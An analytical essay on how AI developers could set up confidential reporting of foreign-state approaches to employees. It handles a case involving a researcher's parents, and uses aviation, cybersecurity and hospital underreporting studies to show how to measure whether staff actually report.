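People who defend computer systems have already tried to adapt aviation reporting to intelligent opponents. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System based on aviation's schemes. It would focus on near misses, in which at least one defence worked. A company that stopped an attack has less to fear from lawsuits and may even want people to hear about it.

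In spring 2021 a Harvard workshop brought together more than 70 experts, mainly to discuss an investigation board for serious cyberattacks. The head of ASRS took part in a session on near misses, and Hooey's slides from that April were probably for it. The slides cover how ASRS works and its use in other fields, but include no proposal for a NASA cybersecurity system. NASA seems only to have explained its model, while others tried to adapt it.

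*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), the workshop's report, gives an example of what near misses can reveal. A security company stopped an attack on its network and traced it to software from its supplier SolarWinds. It didn't investigate further, so it missed the scale of what turned out to be a huge hacking campaign. If it had shared the near miss more widely, someone might have discovered the campaign sooner. An engineer who ignores a $300 offer has also had a near miss that other developers could learn from.

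The workshop did not work out how to keep reporters from being identified. Knake and colleagues list how to copy ASRS's anonymisation as an open research question, and say there wasn't time to study an agency like ASRS in depth. They also warn that attackers will read whatever defenders publish and may change their methods. A published warning can still be useful, though, because, as they point out, many attackers still use well-known weaknesses that software makers have already fixed.

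One proposal is to publish reports with classified appendices. A developer could do something similar by telling all its staff that fake consultancies begin with harmless questions, and giving only other developers' security teams the details that exposed a particular consultancy. If that consultancy is still writing to staff, the developer should tell them its name, even though the foreign intelligence service behind it will probably then abandon it and start another. Keeping quiet would give the developer longer to study the consultancy, but someone might take its money in the meantime.

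The government created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, but it investigated major incidents and didn't collect confidential reports from individuals. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 (Vasquez, 2025), and its future was still uncertain that September, according to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025). The workshop's organisers published a further paper in 2022 on how to set up an investigation board, listed in Shostack + Associates' *Lesson-learning workstream*. The proposal for a cyber version of ASRS has apparently produced papers and research questions, but no working system at NASA. Even if it had succeeded, it would have helped developers share warnings, but not decide what to do for a named employee under pressure.

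### The visit to relatives: first day, week and month

On Sunday a researcher's parents mention that two officials politely asked about the researcher's work and travel plans. The researcher calls the ombudsperson on Tuesday morning.

Before asking for details, the ombudsperson should explain what the company can and can't keep secret. The first questions are about urgent danger: whether the officials threatened anyone, whether they or anyone else asked for information, and whether the researcher is about to travel. The ombudsperson also asks which steps might make things worse for the parents.

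That day the researcher mostly needs practical advice. The officials may be able to listen to family calls, so the researcher shouldn't mention the report on the phone or coach the parents on what to say. Calls should continue as usual, because stopping suddenly could attract attention. The researcher should write down what the parents remember and get expert advice before making any decision about travel.

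Only the ombudsperson needs to know the researcher's name on the first day. The researcher's manager has no reason to know about the visit. The ombudsperson can ask the security team, without naming anyone, whether other employees have reported visits in the same country. If the researcher agrees, one member of the security team can also learn the name and check for attempts to break into the researcher's accounts. If the researcher refuses, the ombudsperson should respect that unless there is immediate danger or someone has asked for confidential material. This carries some risk for the company, but a researcher who lost control of the report on the first day might not report a second visit.

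The researcher's access shouldn't change at this stage. Nobody has asked for anything, and the researcher has given nothing away.

During the first week, the company should offer to pay for the researcher's own lawyer, who can explain the risks of travelling, talking to the FBI or applying for a visa or an export licence. The company can also offer counselling and find an adviser who knows how security services in that country behave. If the researcher's parents want to leave, the company could pay for immigration advice and travel, though it can't promise that either government will allow the move.

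The committee meets that week, with a staff representative the researcher has chosen. The ombudsperson leaves out the researcher's name where possible, but members may still guess it, so they must all keep the case confidential. They should ask what would happen if the officials came back and demanded a file. A threat against the researcher's parents might work if the researcher could copy model weights without anyone else's involvement.

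One useful response is to require two people to approve any copy of the weights made by anyone on the team of eight. The researcher keeps the same projects as the other seven and can truthfully tell the officials that no employee can copy the weights alone. This protects the researcher's parents only if the officials believe it, so the company should announce the rule publicly. It should also apply the rule to several teams at once, because people may otherwise wonder what happened in this one.

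Changes to the researcher's public profile need the same care. If the company removed only the researcher's biography from its website, the officials might notice, so it could shorten everyone's instead.

Sometimes the committee will need to restrict one person. Suppose the officials return in the third week and demand a document. The researcher must report that demand under the mixed rule, and the company now has a reason to remove the researcher's access to the most sensitive files. To judge whether the restriction is fair, the committee can ask whether it would restrict a completely trusted employee in the same danger. If it wouldn't, it is probably reacting to the researcher's nationality or a vague suspicion.

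A fair restriction can still harm the researcher's career, even on full pay. The company should give them work of similar importance and credit them for what they have already done. It should adopt ASAP's practice of keeping remedies out of personnel files. The restriction should end at each two-week review unless the committee renews it, so the researcher doesn't have to argue to get access back. The manager may need to know that the researcher can't open some files, but not why.

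The demand may also change what the researcher wants from the government. They can now decide with the lawyer's help whether to speak to the FBI, which may know whether other families have had similar visits. If the company believes it must report the demand, it should tell the researcher first and leave out their name if the law allows.

| Time since the call | Who knows the name | Help for the researcher | Access |
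| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First day | The ombudsperson | Advice on phone calls and travel | No change |
| First week | Also the lawyer, any committee members who need it and, with consent, one security officer | Legal advice, counselling and help for the parents | Two-person approval for several whole teams |
| First month | The same people, and the FBI if the researcher chooses | Regular calls and help with any new demand | Individual limits only if the danger grows, with a review every two weeks |

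If nothing more happens, the ombudsperson should still call after two weeks and again after a month, because the researcher may have heard something from the parents that seemed too small to report. At the end of the month the committee can close the case, lift any individual restriction and tell the researcher what it did. Unlike NASA, the ombudsperson shouldn't delete the researcher's name yet, because the officials may return when the researcher next books a flight home. The ombudsperson could keep the name in a sealed file for a year after the last contact, then ask the researcher whether to destroy it.

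## Checking whether people report

The number of reports is an ambiguous measure of a reporting scheme, because it rises when staff trust the scheme more but also when foreign states approach more staff. A better check is to find some approaches by another route and see how many of them staff had already reported. US health inspectors have done this for harm to hospital patients and found that hospitals had no record of much of it.

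### Why counting reports isn't enough

Charter companies, which fly aircraft for hire, filed 1,072 ASAP reports in the first half of 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Mid-Year Safety Review* (2025), which covers the foundation's 292 members. The monthly number fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, probably too much to be chance. The foundation suggested several causes, including the end of winter weather and holiday traffic, safer flying, better training, and pilots participating less in the programme. It didn't say how much each had contributed.

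Reports also fell from the previous year, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. The foundation thought safer flying was the more likely explanation, partly because the five most common types of event had all become less frequent. But those numbers would also fall if pilots reported less of everything, and the foundation promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue" in 2026. It also took the increase in reports each winter as a sign of a good reporting culture, and if both rises and falls are treated as good signs, the number of reports can't be used to detect a problem.

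Counts of foreign approaches have the same problem. DCSA, the agency that oversees security at American defence contractors, received more than 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in a year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious (Joyce, 2025, *DCSA Director*). Nobody has published a figure for the contacts that went unreported. In January 2026 the agency began a campaign urging contractors' staff to report more (DCSA, 2026). If the next total is higher, the campaign may have led staff to report a larger share of contacts, or foreign states may have made more approaches.

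The agency's breakdown of methods is also hard to interpret. Résumés sent to contractors made up 28% of the reported attempts, and approaches to experts, including offers of paid consultation, made up 21%. Résumés could be the most common method or just the one staff report most often, because a recruiter can easily forward a suspicious résumé, while an engineer may never mention an odd conversation over drinks.

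A low count can even be a sign that people are not reporting. The US government publishes the share of residents at each nursing home who have had a serious fall, using figures that the homes supply. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), compared those figures with hospital bills. It found that homes had failed to report 43% of the 42,236 falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay in the year to June 2023. Homes with the lowest published fall rates had left out almost two-thirds of these falls, compared with about one-third at homes with the highest rates. One home with the top rating of five stars had reported only 3 of 13.

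The inspectors didn't investigate why, but fall rates count towards a home's star rating, so homes have a reason not to report falls. An AI developer would create a similar incentive if it gave managers a bonus for few foreign approaches to their teams. A target for more reports would be little better, because staff could meet it by forwarding spam.

### Checking hospitals against patients' records

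HHS OIG's hospital studies come closest to the test an AI developer needs. The inspectors started with 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. They screened the patients' medical records for signs of harm and gave the 420 suspicious cases to doctors, who found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, such as infections and severe bleeding from blood thinners. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had a record of each event.

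HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that hospitals had recorded only 40 (14%) of the 293 events they gave information about. Staff had reported just two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. They reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Falls are sudden and obvious, and hospitals often train staff to report them, whereas catheter infections develop slowly and staff may come to regard them as normal.

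Hospital administrators told the inspectors that staff probably hadn't seen most of the unreported events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. These made up 62% of all harmful events. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff had been too busy or had assumed a colleague would do it. If staff had reported all of that 25%, the hospitals would still have recorded only 38% of harmful events.

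The administrators didn't give fear of punishment as a reason staff failed to report. But the inspectors didn't ask the staff who had kept quiet, and managers tend to think better of their hospital's response to mistakes than staff do. The study is good evidence that confusion suppresses reports, but it doesn't show how much of an effect fear has.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, who had suffered 299 harm events. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the events, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025). For another 16%, the inspectors couldn't tell whether the hospitals had captured them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

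| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Where the hospital could have recorded the event | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting or other surveillance systems |
| Recorded | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Investigated by the hospital | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
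| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The main reason for missing events was again that staff didn't consider them harm. This accounted for 46% of the missed events, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. Another 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's illness, and 16% didn't meet the hospital's own criteria. Hospitals said only 8% were events they should have captured.

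The 86% and 49% figures aren't comparable as measures of how willing staff are to report, although the fall is encouraging and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) says it "suggests improvement". The first study counted only incident reporting systems, while the second also counted other ways of noticing harm. Hospitals in the second study most often found the events they captured by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%), so a hospital could have improved its score by buying software, even if its nurses reported no more than before. The hospitals also answered the second survey about five years after the events, compared with about two years for the first, and may have lost more of their records.

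An AI developer should therefore record the share of approaches that employees reported separately from the share it knew about by any means, including its own monitoring. A company that reads everyone's messages might know about a large share of approaches even if its employees report none.

The developer should also give staff examples of what to report. Engineers may not report a $300 offer if they don't think of it as a foreign approach, just as nurses may not report an infection if they don't think of it as harm.

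### The same check at an AI developer

Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, foreign states approach 2% of them in a year, and one in five of those 60 people reports it. The company gets 12 reports. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out reports of messages that turn out to be innocent. If about one report in eight is serious, roughly as at DCSA, the 12 would arrive among nearly 100.)

The next year it gets 24. The rise could have several causes, and one of them is alarming.

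| What happened in the second year | Employees approached | Share who report | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff trust the scheme more | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Foreign states approach more people | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| Approaches quadruple and trust falls by half | 240 | 10% | 24 |

Nothing may have changed, since counts of rare events vary by chance. Using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for this variation, the 95% interval for the underlying average is about 6 to 21 reports a year for a count of 12, and about 15 to 36 for a count of 24. If the average had stayed the same, a total of 36 reports over two years would split at least as unevenly as 12 and 24 about 7% of the time.

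Even that calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the reports are independent. A single fake consultancy may write to 30 employees in one afternoon, and if 12 of them report it, the company's count doubles.

To estimate the share of people who report, the company needs a way to find approaches that doesn't depend on reports. Hospitals can check patients' medical records, and the company can search its email system. When the FBI or another developer names a fake consultancy, the security team can look for messages from it. Suppose the search finds 10 employees who received a request, and 5 of them had already reported it. The best estimate is that employees report half of such approaches, but with only 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

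If the company also has 12 reports in total, a reporting rate of 50% would imply about 24 approaches that year. A rate of 19% would imply about 64, and 81% about 15. The company would learn that its count was incomplete, but not whether it had missed a few approaches or dozens.

The company should count only the reports that arrived before it warned staff about the consultancy, since a warning will prompt people to report. To protect the people being checked, the security team could give the 10 names to the ombudsperson, who would look up how many had reported and release only a yearly total. If the ombudsperson answered each search separately, the security team would learn who had kept quiet if the result was 0 out of 10, and who had reported confidentially if it was 10 out of 10. The company should still warn everyone on the list about the consultancy, whether or not they reported it.

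An email search can't find the officials who visited a researcher's parents, or a stranger who showed an employee photographs of their sister's house. It mostly finds approaches like the unanswered offer. The company could therefore measure a high reporting rate while employees threatened by a foreign state still said nothing. An arrest or a foreign agent's records might eventually reveal some of those cases, but too few and too late to judge the scheme each year.

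### Asking staff and testing them

An anonymous survey can reach people who told nobody about an approach. The company could ask staff whether anyone outside the company had tried to get confidential information from them in the past year, whether they reported it, and if not, why not. This would improve on the hospital studies because people who stayed silent could give their own reasons.

The survey results will be hard to interpret because approaches are rare. Suppose 1,800 of the 3,000 employees answer, including 36 of the 60 people whom a foreign state approached. If 1% of everyone else ticks the wrong box or mistakes a pushy salesman for a spy, the survey will add about 18 false cases to the 36 real ones. Even without those errors, if 7 of the 36 had reported the approach, that would be compatible with a reporting rate of roughly 8% to 36%. The survey also shouldn't ask for people's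 team or nationality, because an employee who gave away a file may not believe that any survey is anonymous, particularly one that asks for those details.

Surveys are much better at measuring trust. The company can ask all 1,800 people whether they know where to report and whether they think it would keep its promises, so it could detect a change of a few percentage points. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than past behavior, but a sudden fall in trust would be a reason to check whether the company had broken a promise.

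The company could instead test staff with simulated approaches, as MITRE's psychologists did when they sent 300 employees messages from a fake recruiter. The company would then know how many people received an approach. If 39% of 300 people report, the true rate is probably between about 33% and 45%, which is far more precise than an estimate from 10 real approaches. The company could repeat the test after changing the reporting form to see whether the change helped.

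Such exercises can damage trust. An employee who finds out that the recruiter was really the security team may wonder what else the company is faking. Staff may also start to assume that real approaches are tests and ignore them. The company can reduce these risks by announcing that it runs exercises, agreeing the messages with staff representatives beforehand, recording only totals and punishing nobody for the result. Each exercise should end after the first message. If a fake recruiter offered money, the company might tempt someone into misconduct they would not otherwise have committed.

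An exercise should never simulate a threat or a visit to someone's relatives. That would frighten people who had done nothing wrong, and an employee who had been through it might not trust the ombudsperson when a real threat came. Exercises can therefore test whether staff notice an odd message and know where to send it, but not whether someone who is frightened or has taken money would come forward.

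### Measuring delay and what happens after a report

Another possible measure is delay, the number of days between the first request for something confidential and the report. But this leaves out everyone who never reports, so the measured delay can rise when the scheme improves and some of those people start to report late.

Suppose a company receives 12 reports in the first year, 11 of them within 10 days of the approach. In the second year it again receives 12 reports, 11 of them prompt, and its promise to late reporters also persuades eight more people to describe approaches from months earlier. The share of prompt reports falls from 92% to 55%, even though the company received as many prompt reports as before and eight late ones it would otherwise never have had. The company should publish the numbers of prompt and late reports separately and not try to raise the share that are prompt.

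The company can also count what it did with each report directly from its files, without statistics. Hospitals in the 2025 study had investigated only 17 of 48 captured events. They told the inspectors that they had thought the others unavoidable, already dealt with or a known risk of treatment. Staff had much the same reasons for not reporting events. A developer should know how many reporters got an answer, how long the security team took to warn others, and how many reports led to a change, because going from 12 reports to 24 would not be an achievement if it did nothing with most of them.

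The most direct way to test the promises is to check what later happens to the people who relied on them. An outside auditor could compare reporters' pay, promotions, projects and departures with those of similar colleagues one and two years after the report. If many reporters have relatives in country X, the auditor should compare them with colleagues who do too. Otherwise, discrimination against staff from that country would look like retaliation for reporting.

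With 12 reporters, though, even serious retaliation could be hard to detect. If a quarter of comparable employees are promoted over two years, about three of the 12 reporters should be too. But even without retaliation, there is about a 16% chance that one or none would be. The auditor should therefore also read each file and ask each reporter whether the company kept its word. The ombudsperson would have to keep the names for two years to make this possible, so reporters should be able to refuse.

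The auditor should publish the results only as totals covering several years. If it announced that 11 of last year's 12 reporters still work at the company, people would be tempted to guess which reporter had left.

### What developers could learn by pooling their results

If several developers pooled their cases, they would have enough to narrow some of these ranges. The table assumes that staff reported half of the approaches that became known in some other way.

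| Approaches known by another route | Already reported | Range for the true reporting rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (one developer) | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 40 (four developers) | 20 | 34% to 66% |
| 100 (ten developers) | 50 | 40% to 60% |

The check on careers would also improve. If ten developers had 120 reporters in total, those reporters should get about 30 promotions, and chance would be very unlikely to explain a total of only 10.

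Pooling reports would also reveal more approaches to check. If someone at one company reports a fake consultancy, a shared body can pass its name to other developers, who can then search their own email for it and find approaches that their staff didn't report.

The developers would have to agree on what to count. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* notes that hospitals define harm so differently that an event one hospital wants reported may not count at another. HHS OIG recommended a common list of reportable events in 2012 and was still asking federal agencies to align their definitions in 2025. AI developers could settle this before they have years of incompatible records. For example, they could count one approach for each employee who receives a request, and separately record how many front companies were involved.

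They would also have to send in their figures. In the 2025 study, state or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and they reported five. Some hospitals had misunderstood the criteria, and others couldn't say whether they had reported the event. The shared body should audit a sample of each developer's records, because a developer with few reports may have failed to send others.

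A pooled figure can also hide a bad scheme. If staff at nine developers report 55% of approaches and staff at the tenth report 5%, the combined rate is still a respectable-looking 50%. With 10 known approaches at each developer, the shared body could probably tell that something was wrong at the tenth, but it couldn't reliably rank the other nine. It should give each developer its own result privately and publish only the total, because a public ranking would give developers a reason to hide approaches, just as nursing homes have a reason to underreport falls.
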